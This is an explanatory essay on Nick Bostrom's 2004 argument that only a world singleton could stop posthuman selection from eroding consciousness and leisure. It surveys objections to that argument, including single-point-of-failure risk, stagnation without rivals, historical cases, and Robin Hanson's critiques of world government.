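# Early objections to a world singleton as the remedy for posthuman selection, 2004 to 2013

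## The 2004 argument that only a single world authority could steer posthuman evolution

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level and can stop any threat to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in the late 1990s. In its best-known use, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that once technology allows minds to copy and redesign themselves, competition among them could slowly eliminate things people value, such as consciousness, play and love. If competition does lead there by default, he argued, only a singleton could prevent it. Over the next decade, a number of writers, including Bostrom, objected that a singleton might become a permanent tyranny, stagnate for lack of rivals, or ruin everybody at once through a single mistake. It was also unclear who would have the right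 to establish one, and whether anyone could do so without a catastrophic war.

### Uploads and the two scenarios

The argument concerns posthumans, a loose name for the beings that might follow present-day people: artificial intelligences, humans with altered bodies and brains, and uploads, which are human minds that run as software. Bostrom (2007), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes three steps for making an upload. First, a scanner records a particular brain in great detail, perhaps by passing thin slices of preserved tissue under an array of microscopes. Image-processing software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure. If this worked, the upload would have the original person's memory and personality and could inhabit a robot body or a virtual world.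 Bostrom leaves open whether it would be the same person.

The ease of copying software matters for evolution. An upload could be copied as quickly as any other large piece of software, perhaps in minutes or hours, and the copy would immediately have all the original's skills. Human parents can have about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom therefore says an upload population could double in days or less, and he thinks artificial intelligences could reproduce just as fast.

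Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and types that multiply at different rates. Uploads would meet all three conditions, since they would differ in character, copies would share the character of their originals, and some uploads would want more copies of themselves than others. This process, posthuman selection, might change a society of uploads within years, whereas selection among biological humans is too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

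Bostrom sketches two ways in which posthuman evolution could go wrong. In the first, the "Mindless Outsourcers", researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that conform to a common standard work together more easily and earn more. Uploads then begin to buy abilities they used to have. An upload that rents arithmetic from a specialist firm no longer needs its own. The same goes for language, and eventually for decisions about its own life, which it can leave to a hired module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves, and Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans or grow their own vegetables. They would be less efficient, and over time the others would crowd them out. This would leave a clever and productive economy of modules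 and vast colonies of modules, in which perhaps nothing is conscious.

Bostrom worries that this world might contain no conscious beings at all. The loss of biological humans does not trouble him, because it seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. People today value corporations and states only for what they do for the people in them, and wind them up without remorse when they serve nobody. A world made up entirely of such structures could be enormously rich with no one there to benefit, in a sense an "uninhabited society". He concedes that the scenario may fail for an engineering reason. Mathematics, language and executive modules might have to fit one another so closely that the most efficient bundle of abilities is about the size of a human mind. But the human type of mind may also be the best design only under the constraints of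 human neurology, which would no longer apply once modules could be copied at will and exchange signals at high bandwidth.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the winners may well be conscious but have no experiences worth having. Much of the meaning of human life arguably depends on things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, conversation and parenting. A taste for these things helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not keep doing so. The fittest agents of the future might do nothing but dull, repetitive work, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

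Bostrom calls beings that keep both consciousness and such pursuits eudaemonic agents, from the Greek word for flourishing. They could lose out in two ways. Rivals might take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents died out, which is the usual ecological outcome. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom counts even the second outcome as a disaster, because the fastest-multiplying beings would consume space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. This judgement assumes that it matters a great deal how many good lives there are, and not only that there are some. Someone content with a secure and happy minority would find the second outcome tolerable and would see much less need for a world authority.

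### Why the past is a poor guide

Bostrom thinks evolution's past success is weaker evidence than it looks that evolution will continue to go well. He calls confidence of this sort the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's optimist. Evolution has led from simple replicators to creatures with language and reason, but suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arose, it died out before intelligent observers evolved. Observers would still find themselves on one of the remaining planets, looking back at a long run of success, whether that success had been likely or a fluke. Even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, that would be little evidence about the next stage.

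His more specific reply is that the human species is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's traits are not the ones their current environment rewards. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would eventually close this gap, for example by favoring people who directly want many descendants or instinctively dislike birth control. Culture might close it sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects all birth control, have grown by averaging nine children per woman.

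Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has long done so because people reproduce slowly and have little desire to reproduce faster. Uploads could copy themselves quickly, and selection would favour those that wanted to. No economy could keep up with a population that doubled in days. Even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would add resources at a rate that grew only with the square of time, while unchecked copying is exponential. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would very quickly go bankrupt. Income would fall towards subsistence, much as Thomas Malthus had predicted for the working class of his day, leaving uploads with little to spare for hobbies.

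Bostrom also considers a more hopeful possibility, that play, art or even consciousness would survive among posthumans as signals of fitness. Biologists explain much animal and human display this way. A peacock's tail, for example, is hard to fake because only a fit peacock can bear the handicap. Bostrom cannot rule this possibility out but gives reasons to doubt it. Many displays in nature serve sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. Posthumans might also have easier ways to prove their qualities, such as auditors who inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. And a signal that is hard to fake need not have any value in itself, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed accumulated wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

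### From individual restraint to a world power

If things really are heading toward one of the two scenarios, individual restraint would not help, because those who restrained themselves would by assumption lose ground. Bostrom sees only two kinds of solution. People could keep the unwanted types from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic types were among those that did well.

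Error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make random copying errors a negligible source of unwanted types. But new types also arise when uploads exchange modules, enhance themselves, grow up or pick up new ideas, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing them all might require a completely static society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Some unwanted types also exist already, since some people now alive would surely upload if they could, make a great many copies of themselves, and gladly give up leisure to make more. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population, and their copies would go on to dominate it. He therefore gives prevention only an auxiliary role, for instance in laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

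Bostrom's second solution is to change what he calls the fitness function, the rule by which nature and institutions together determine which types multiply. Laws, customs and other people's attitudes already form part of it, but societies shape them without much thought, and he proposes that they do so deliberately. Banning outsourcing would be expensive, since outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. It would be better to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, with the tax just high enough for those minds to thrive. Outsourcing would then continue where it brought the greatest returns. Some non-eudaemonic agents could also remain. Property-owning robots without feelings, for example, might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more, even if their share was smaller. The only dangerous agents are those that shrink the niches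 in which eudaemonic types can live.

An economist might ask why any tax is necessary. People who value eudaemonic lives can spend their own money on them, and nobody today thinks the state must tax investment to make people consume enough. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Property rights may fail. Non-eudaemonic agents that had become immensely powerful might simply rob the others, in a coup or in a series of small assaults, or might influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Even perfect enforcement of existing rights would not cover the unclaimed resources of space.
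- Values may drift. Eudaemonic agents might change their preferences, or have offspring with different ones, and unless at least as many converts came the other way the type would dwindle. Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard, a pact by which an upload gives a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse changes that its earlier self would not have approved.
- The survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, something from which everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want it to continue, and each might reason that one contribution makes no difference and spend the money elsewhere.

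The second of these seems the hardest to escape over very long periods, because it requires only a small imbalance between departures and returns, with no theft or free-riding. The first is a problem for Bostrom's own remedy too, because agents rich enough to buy favourable laws could try to capture whoever sets the tax.

A tax requires a power that can levy it, and a single country or coalition might well control evolution within its own borders. But Bostrom argues that favouring eudaemonic activities would reduce its output. Rivals that cared only about output would grow faster, and selection would start again among countries. In the long run the eudaemonic powers would shrink to the margins, disappear, or give up their policies, perhaps early if they foresaw the outcome. Only a power without external competitors would avoid this, since there would be no higher level at which selection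 could penalise it for the lost output. Bostrom mentions that a general war for resources might end in a stable victorious alliance with some eudaemonic members, but such an alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route.

### Selection at two levels, with numbers

A small calculation makes the mechanism easier to see. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Bostrom. Suppose that 1% of an upload population belongs to a type that has given up all leisure, and that this type multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest, so that where 100 ordinary uploads leave 200 successors, 100 of the fast type leave 202. The ratio of fast to ordinary uploads starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After *n* generations it is 1.01ⁿ / 99. The two types are equally common when 1.01ⁿ = 99, which gives

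*n* = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462.

After another 462 generations the starting positions have reversed, and the fast type makes up 99% of the population.

At 25 years to a generation, 462 generations take humans about 11,500 years, but software that copies itself once a day gets through them in about fifteen months. Keeping the fast type rare at the start gains surprisingly little time. If only one upload in a million belonged to it, it would still reach half the population after about 1,390 generations, which is only three times as long even though the starting share is 10,000 times smaller. This is why Bostrom gives so little weight to prevention, since a handful of people who want to multiply is enough for the fast type to spread.

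The fifteen-month figure holds only if turnover stays rapid throughout, which is doubtful. No population could double 462 times, because 2⁴⁶² is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The available computers would be full long before that, and a new copy could then run only if an old one stopped. The speed of selection would depend on how quickly one upload displaced another, and strong property rights that kept existing uploads running could slow it a great deal.

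The same population could instead be divided into two blocs of equal size, each with 1% of the fast type. Only the first bloc taxes its fast growers, by exactly enough to remove their advantage, so its mixture stays at 99 to 1 forever.

| Generations | Fast type's share of the untaxed bloc | Taxing bloc's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 200 | 7% | 48% |
| 462 | 50% | 34% |
| 700 | 91% | 8% |
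| 924 | 99% | 1% |

For the first 200 generations the taxing bloc would hardly notice the effect. By the end its share of the world has shrunk to a hundredth, even though the policy has worked perfectly within its borders. The example assumes that the advantage stays constant and that the blocs neither trade nor fight. A taxing bloc could soften the result by investing in its rival's faster economy and living partly off the returns, but it would then depend on the rival's willingness to respect foreign property, which is the first thing Bostrom doubts.

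### What counts as a singleton

The power that could stop this is much more abstract than a world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal published the following year, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and would effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Two singletons could exist in one universe, as long as they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

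Many kinds of arrangement fit the definition. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else was strong enough to thwart, or an upload that had enhanced itself far beyond everyone else and taken over the world. It need not involve a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who held them, as the agency. A moral code could also be a singleton if it were detailed enough to produce coordinated action across the world. Suppose the code required its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents had adopted it and could tell who complied, the rest would find it in their interest to join.

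Bostrom stresses in both texts that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. It could allow novelty and experiment because it could still step in later if something turned dangerous. For a singleton spread over interstellar distances, Bostrom suggests giving every colonising probe a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to its progeny. A singleton that could not yet do this reliably could postpone wide-ranging colonisation until it could.

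All varieties of singleton can solve global coordination problems. Besides undesirable evolution, Bostrom lists among these problems arms races with weapons that could cause extinction, a wasteful race to colonise space, and the extreme inequality that might follow if one state or group obtained a decisive technological lead. The same note sets out disadvantages of a singleton.

Because the definition is so broad, the claim that "only a singleton" could control evolution is less demanding than it sounds. A lasting, reliably enforced agreement among the great powers to tax their fastest growers would count. The argument excludes a world of independent powers that can abandon the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome. The breadth also complicates the objections, since one that defeats the case for a world dictatorship may not apply to a shared moral code.

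### Where the idea came from

Bostrom had been working on the concept for at least six years when the 2004 paper appeared. Much of the early discussion was on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson announced on the list a paper about interstellar colonisation, which became the model of uncontrolled competition that Bostrom cited most often.

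In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. He imagined a wave of colonisation in which "seeds" land at "oases", chiefly stars, grow colonies there, and launch new seeds further out. He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. He also assumed that colonists' values differ or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them. Over enough time, selection then determines behaviour at the frontier, whatever most colonists might prefer, because only colonists whose strategy kept them at the front are still there.

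Let *R* be the resources that a colony has gathered by the time it launches its seeds, *C* the resources needed for one seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. While there are still plenty of empty oases, each colony produces *G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*) successful seeds on average. If *x* is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and *T* is the time between them, the frontier moves at speed *x* / *T*. Selection pushes colonists towards the strategy that maximises this speed while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were above 1 at the front, some colonists could use their surplus to leave a little earlier or fly a little further, and their descendants would become the new front. This removes the surplus, so in Hanson's result only one seed from each frontier oasis survives on average to found a colony, and colonists use the rest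 of their resources for speed.

In a message to the list on 22 November 1998, Bostrom gave Hanson's race as an example of a scenario that a singleton would rule out, because the race would be wasteful for the world as a whole. He wrote that the idea of a singleton had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind, and that it did not specify what the efficiency was for. In an earlier message, of 8 September, he had defined a singleton as a power without external competition, limited only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he warned that a singleton would not necessarily end all competition, since it could choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside it. The 2005 definition also requires that a singleton have no rivals, and adds the power to suppress internal threats.

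Later work on space settlement has questioned how much selection a colonisation race would involve. Hanson assumed short hops and therefore a great many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models seeds that travel very long distances, with few generations between the first launch and the last landing. This matters because small advantages take many generations to show, as in the example of the two upload types, where an advantage of 1% needs hundreds. Colonists in the *Space races* model might therefore behave quite differently from Hanson's. Hanson (2008) himself left the outcome open, writing that whether the future belongs to those who strip their surroundings as fast as possible would depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

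Bostrom circulated a draft of the evolution paper in May 2001. An outline of it appeared in print first, in an appendix to Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, which surveys ways humanity could become extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The outline's eleven steps run from the slowness of human reproduction to the need for a singleton. Here Bostrom calls the losing side simply "hobbyists", who spend part of their resources on unproductive pursuits. He presents the steps as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. He classes the outcome among the "whimpers", his name for existential disasters that unfold gradually after a posthuman civilisation has arisen.

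### The condition attached to the conclusion

Bostrom aims mainly to undermine confidence that evolution will take care of itself. He does not claim that either bad scenario will happen, and he writes that there is no strong reason for or against assuming that one is the default. He concludes that if future competition favours agents without consciousness or leisure, the only way to avoid a long-term disaster is to take control of evolution, which only a singleton could do. A reader who thinks conscious and playful minds will probably remain competitive can accept all of this and still doubt that a singleton is necessary.

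In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom doubts that people can wait to see whether the condition holds. Human values might take a long time to erode, but once the erosion had begun it could be difficult or impossible to halt, and the only feasible defence might be to keep it from starting. That would favour acting before people know whether the condition holds. The 2004 paper ends more cautiously. Bostrom writes that even for someone convinced that a singleton is the only remedy, it is a separate question what policies to promote now, because creating a singleton would reduce some risks and might increase others, such as the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

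## 2004 to 2006: a single point of failure, and stagnation without rivals

The 2004 paper ends with one sentence of warning about what a singleton might do. Bostrom said more the following year in the fourth part of *What is a Singleton?*, a list of disadvantages less than a page long. It contains the first clear statement in this debate of two objections that critics have repeated ever since. The first is that a singleton would be a single point of failure, meaning that its breakdown would bring down everything that depends on it. The second is that a singleton that stagnated would have no neighbours to push it to change.

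### How a divided world repairs its failures

The main risk, Bostrom writes, is that the singleton turns out to be a bad one. States can turn bad as well, but a bad state ruins its own country and perhaps some neighbours, whereas a bad singleton ruins a civilisation. "All the eggs are in one basket." So far this is only a point about spreading risk, familiar to any investor. Bostrom goes on to argue that a divided world also has ways of repairing failed states, or at least of containing them. He mentions five:

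- Other states may overtake a country that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system.
- Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Technology and scientific knowledge developed elsewhere may eventually seep in.
- More flourishing societies may serve as a model and inspire reform or revolution.

East Germany went through most of these. West Germany overtook it economically, roughly three million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and West German television showed those who stayed how West Germans lived. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, a new wave of emigrants helped bring the government down. If the same government had ruled the whole planet, East Germans would have had no other country to move to or compare with their own.

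The five processes are less reliable than they look in the list. North Korea has been far poorer than South Korea for decades, many people have fled, and smuggled films have shown others what life in the South is like, but the regime is still there. The value of having neighbours depends on how often they correct a bad state, and Bostrom gives no estimate of this.

Emigration has attracted the most attention from later critics. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the law professor Ilya Somin supports globalisation and does not defend national sovereignty for its own sake. He objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. He also expects voters to know even less about a world government than they do about national ones. A reader had already made the point about emigration in a 2005 comment on a post by the economist Bryan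 Caplan at Econlib. The reader argued that officials already disregard constitutional limits on their power and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave.

Another reader, Herb Kahler, replied that neighbours also help despots, who can use an external enemy to justify extraordinary powers. A world federation would have no such enemy, and no army for a would-be despot to take over. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's list, which includes only the benefits of having neighbours. Neighbours also invade well-run countries or frighten them into giving up liberties.

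Bostrom's note also says that some kinds of singleton would add layers of administration. Whether the resulting inefficiency would outweigh the gains from coordination depends on the singleton's structure and technology, and on the severity of the problems that only a singleton can solve. He warns against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which he associates with rigidity, lack of imagination, micromanagement and a tendency to expand its own powers. A singleton that took the form of a shared moral code, for instance, might have no officials at all. But the singleton in the 2004 argument has to tax some types of mind and subsidise others. It must decide which minds belong to which type, in a population that can change within days, and keep doing so as the taxed minds try to get reclassified. It is hard to see how it could do this without a great deal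 of administration.

### Ten states and one

A made-up example can distinguish spreading risk from repairing failures. Suppose a single world state has a 10% chance of failing over some period, and that the whole world is lost if it does. Now suppose the world is instead divided into ten equal states, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. On average one state fails, so the expected loss is still 10% of the world.

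Division into ten states does change the range of outcomes. The chance that at least one state fails is 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, but the chance that at least half fail is only about 1 in 600. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a partial loss is. If losing ten states is exactly ten times as bad as losing one, the two arrangements are equally good. But nine surviving good states can resettle and rebuild the tenth, while nobody can rebuild if all ten are lost. Anyone who cares about existential risk therefore has a strong reason to prefer the ten states, even though the average loss is the same.

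The average loss falls only if something repairs the failed states. If neighbours reform nine in ten of them, the expected loss falls from 10% to 1%. A world state has no neighbours to reform it, so its expected loss stays at 10%.

These results depend on the states failing independently. If half of each state's risk instead comes from a common cause, such as an ideology or technology that every country adopts, there is a 5% chance that all ten go bad together, with no healthy neighbour left to reform them. Otherwise each state has a separate risk of about 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The expected loss after repairs is now 5.5%.

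| Arrangement | Average share of the world lost | Chance of losing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One world state | 10% | 10% |
| Ten states, independent failures, no repair | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten states, independent failures, neighbours reform nine in ten | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten states, half the risk shared, same rate of reform | 5.5% | 5% |
| Ten states, all the risk shared | 10% | 10% |

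If all the risk is shared, ten states are no safer than one.

The example also assumes that failures don't spread. When they do, division can make things worse. If ten states each had a weapon that could kill everyone and an independent 1% chance of using it, the world's chance of destruction would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. With a single owner it would be 1%. The case for a single authority is strongest for failures that spread.

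### When competition is the common cause

Bostrom could best reply that posthuman selection is a common cause of failure. Every independent state would come under the same pressure to stop taxing its fastest growers, so the ten states would not fail independently. The last row of the table may even understate the divided world's risk. If selection is bound to prevail in the end, that world's chance of losing everything is close to 100%, and a 10% risk of a bad singleton looks worth taking.

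Selection would also turn some of Bostrom's five repair processes into causes of failure. Rivals would overtake a country that produced less, whether because its economic system was ruinous or because it chose to protect leisure. Emigration could undermine the tax, since the fastest growers would gain the most by moving somewhere without it. Incoming technology would include new ways to outsource parts of the mind. The states strong enough to intervene abroad would tend to be those that had sacrificed everything else to output. Only the power of example might still help, if people saw a wealthy but joyless neighbour and decided they did not want to live like that.

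Bostrom treats being overtaken as a remedy in the note and as the problem in the 2004 paper, and he does not comment on the difference. The two texts are still consistent because they concern different kinds of failure. A country whose economic planning causes famines produces less, and its competitors gain on it. A society whose members have gradually stopped being conscious might produce more. Competition between states therefore corrects failures that lower output but encourages those that raise output at the expense of people's lives. This gives people who mostly fear tyranny and gross mismanagement a reason to prefer many states, and people who fear the slow loss of consciousness and play a reason to prefer one.

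### The fossilized world

A singleton might avoid every disaster and still stagnate. In 2004 Bostrom had already rejected one version of this future, the static society that might be needed to keep unwanted types of mind from arising. He called this society, which would ban individual experiment and enhancement, a "fossilized world". A footnote cites Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, in which a World State keeps its citizens contented and suppresses science and art that might disturb them. Bostrom therefore needed a singleton that could control evolution without stopping all other change.

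His first answer was that the singleton could step in later, "to protect its constitution", if some novelty turned malignant. Most countries already deal with new products and new religions this way, and it would probably work for many kinds of novelty. It works less well for novelty that makes the innovators powerful. A group of uploads that found a much better way to organise itself could become too strong to stop while the authorities were still deciding whether it was dangerous, so a cautious singleton would probably intervene early and often against such discoveries. The erosion of values Bostrom feared could also affect the people or machines that decide when to intervene.

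Watching for threats to the constitution is also an odd way to guard against stagnation. A society that has stopped changing poses no such threat, and its rulers might see the lack of change as a success.

Bostrom adds a second answer in the 2005 note, where he suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies and regional diversity". If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might also increase diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a solution, keep the best and vary those again.

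Diversity allowed by a central authority could provide many of the benefits of rivalry. Regions with different laws could overtake one another, people could move between them, and inventions and examples could spread. The authority could step in where a region became a tyranny, perhaps more reliably than foreign governments do now. A reader replying to one of Hanson's later essays on his blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that centralised systems succeed when their parts act independently, so that surviving parts can take over from failed ones, and fail when they control their parts so tightly that the whole can only fail at once. The reader thought a successful world government would deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units.

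But while regions can learn from each other's mistakes in schooling or farming, a mistake by the central authority applies to all of them. Bostrom attributes the policy of allowing regional diversity to a *good* singleton, but the danger he is discussing is a bad one, which could abolish that diversity. A constitution might forbid this, but someone would have to enforce it against the centre, and a singleton can by definition stop any internal threat to its supremacy. If regions could successfully defy it, the world would be multipolar again. Otherwise, they would keep their differences only for as long as the centre allowed.

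This dilemma is sharpest for a dictator or a single machine. A singleton can also be a stable alliance of leading powers, or a republic in which courts and parliaments restrain one another. Such a singleton could have several independent judges of how well things were going, even with only one final decision procedure for the world. These judges could still all make the same mistake, because nobody would be outside the system to show that something else was possible.

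Evolutionary algorithms have a related limit, because they search for better ways to reach a goal that somebody has already chosen. Bostrom says a machine singleton might use them if that helped it achieve its goals. If those goals were wrong, more experiments would produce better ways of pursuing them. Rival states differ in their goals as well as their methods. This is wasteful, but it gives a mistaken goal some chance of being exposed.

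The online dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government* summarises the remaining disagreement. One speaker argues that a well-constructed world government could survive without competitive pressure, and regards liberal democracy as a decent first step towards finding the right form for one. The other replies that survival is not enough, because people want a competent and benevolent government, and argues that large organisations naturally tend towards dysfunction and only competition keeps them working.

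### Egypt, Japan and China

In the 2005 discussion at Econlib, the commenter Tim Worstall pointed out that some states with no outside pressure to change had lasted a very long time, Egypt for thousands of years. He thought a world government would have the same problem, and asked, "Who would know what to compare it with?"

Ancient Egypt was less isolated than this suggests. Its kings traded, fought and made treaties with the states of the Near East, and the country split several times between rival dynasties. The Hyksos, rulers of foreign origin, held the north for about a century, around the time Egyptians adopted the horse-drawn chariot. Later, Nubians, Assyrians and Persians conquered the country. Egyptian kingship, religion and art did show extraordinary continuity, but if anything this suggests that a society with neighbours can still go a very long time without fundamental change.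 "Totalitarian" is also a strange word for a government that could not supervise most of its subjects' daily lives.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, is a better test because its isolation was a deliberate policy. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade its subjects to go abroad and expelled the Portuguese. After that the only Europeans allowed to trade were the Dutch, on a small island at Nagasaki, though trade with China and Korea continued. Even so, Edo, now Tokyo, became one of the largest cities in the world, farming and commerce developed, and many ordinary people learned to read. But Japan fell far behind in military technology. It had produced firearms in great numbers during the civil wars of the sixteenth century, and after two centuries of peace its guns were much the same, while European and American guns had improved greatly.

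American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports, and fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen. The shoguns had left some 260 domains to local lords with their own finances and soldiers, an arrangement similar to Bostrom's regional diversity. Two of these domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, secretly sent students to Britain, bought Western weapons and led the overthrow. Diversity within Japan mattered a great deal, but mainly once a threat from outside had shown how far behind the country was. That diversity worked because the domains were strong enough to defeat the central government, which the regions of a singleton could not be.

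The most often cited comparison is between unified China and divided Europe. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, and then it stopped. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond blamed political unity, since a decision at one court ended the voyages for the whole country. In Europe, by contrast, several patrons refused Columbus before the Spanish monarchs, who had also turned him down at first, backed him. The historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's later growth depended on no one rebuilding the Roman Empire.

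Other scholars blame unity less. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China had living standards close to those of north-western Europe until the second half of the eighteenth century, and that Europe then pulled ahead largely because of its well-placed coal and the resources of the Americas. If he is right, unification had not held China back for most of its history. Many of the most important Chinese inventions also date from the Song dynasty, but the Song shared the region with powerful northern rivals, so the example can support either side.

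The closest historical match to the ten-state calculation is *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng. They argue that a unified empire could defend itself more cheaply, with lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but was more vulnerable to occasional disasters. Division made Europe safer from such disasters but brought frequent wars, which were also disastrous for the people who lived through them.

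None of these places was a singleton. China had dangerous neighbours on the steppe, and both Mongols and Manchus conquered it. There are very few cases, and writers tend to pick them after the outcome is known. A modern world government could also learn from the example of the Ming fleets and fund competing research programmes, as many national governments now do. Moreover, the cases mostly measure wealth and military technology, and Bostrom never denied that competition promotes these.

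### Hanson on rot and collective suicide

Hanson's model of a wasteful race to colonise space gave Bostrom one of his main arguments for a singleton, but Hanson has become a persistent critic of world government. In *Will World Government Rot?*, posted on Overcoming Bias by 2023, he accepts that larger governments can provide global public goods, suppress war and make trade easier. The known costs he lists include the "single point of failure", which he links to global suicide and entrenched totalitarianism. He adds a cost that he thinks other writers have neglected, which is that some systems slowly rot, while others, such as biospheres and open industries, keep innovating.

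His clearest example is software. Programmers add features hastily, once separate parts come to depend on each other, and each further change becomes more expensive. Owners can reorganise the code to regain some flexibility, but they almost always eventually discard a large system and write a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems behave similarly, with occasional reorganisations such as Justinian's simplification of Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with few firms innovate less. A biosphere can last for billions of years even though its organisms decay and die, because new ones replace them. On this view, a divided world can tolerate decaying governments because others can take over, but a world government would have no replacement.

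Hanson presents these as analogies, and he ends with questions, including whether a very simple and modular world government might escape rot. Some of his evidence is also less one-sided than the word "rot" suggests. He cites work showing that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age. The studies of industrial concentration he cites test an inverted-U relationship, in which innovation is greatest at a moderate level of competition and falls with either more or less.

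In December 2023 he added a reference to a study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *The vulnerability of aging states*, which found that a state's risk of ending rose for roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. This supports the idea of political ageing, but most of those states had neighbours, and strong neighbours often conquer a weakened state. A world government that grew equally weak might survive much longer in that condition. It might also break up into rivals again, which would partly answer the objection.

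Hanson has also argued that a world government raises the risk of collective suicide. He starts from an analogy with a single person, which readers discussed on Overcoming Bias. If your mood changes every month, and you die in any month when it turns suicidal, you need about a thousand good months in a row to live 83 years. If the chance of a suicidal mood is 1 in 1,000 each month, you have only a 37% chance of living that long. A civilisation that hopes to last for trillions of years, under one government whose moods can change quickly, would have to avoid a suicidal mood for far longer.

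One reader calculated the risk for a milder version, in which a suicidal mood must last a whole year and is as common in a world government as suicide is among individuals, at 13.42 per 100,000 a year. The government would then have a 98.67% chance of surviving a century and about a 26% chance of surviving ten thousand years. The rate is arbitrary, since nobody has evidence about how often governments want to destroy their own populations. Other readers doubted that governments have such moods. They argued that a change of opinion must last for years to get through elections and legislatures, and that opinions that move far in one direction usually move back. One reader added that war between nation states is the main cause of mass suicide, so abolishing those states should lower the risk.

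That last reply is strong where a single state could kill everyone, as when ten states each own a doomsday weapon. Hanson's argument is more persuasive for slower kinds of self-destruction, such as a policy of having no children or a refusal to deal with a growing danger, because many independent states would have to make the same fatal choice that a world government would only have to make once.

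### From world government to world culture

Since 2024 Hanson's main concern has been what he calls cultural drift, and it no longer depends on anyone founding a world government. In a talk that year at Manifest, a forecasting conference, he began with biology. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he holds that selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. The modern world has many innovations within cultures but very little selection between them.

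The fullest short version is *Our Big Oops*, an essay from early 2025. Hanson compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver sees and steers well enough for the speed and the bends. Cultural evolution likewise needs enough variety and strong enough selection to keep up with changes in the environment and with a culture's own random drift. He argues that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and their environment changed slowly. War, famine or disease weakened any culture that drifted into harmful habits, and its neighbours soon replaced it.

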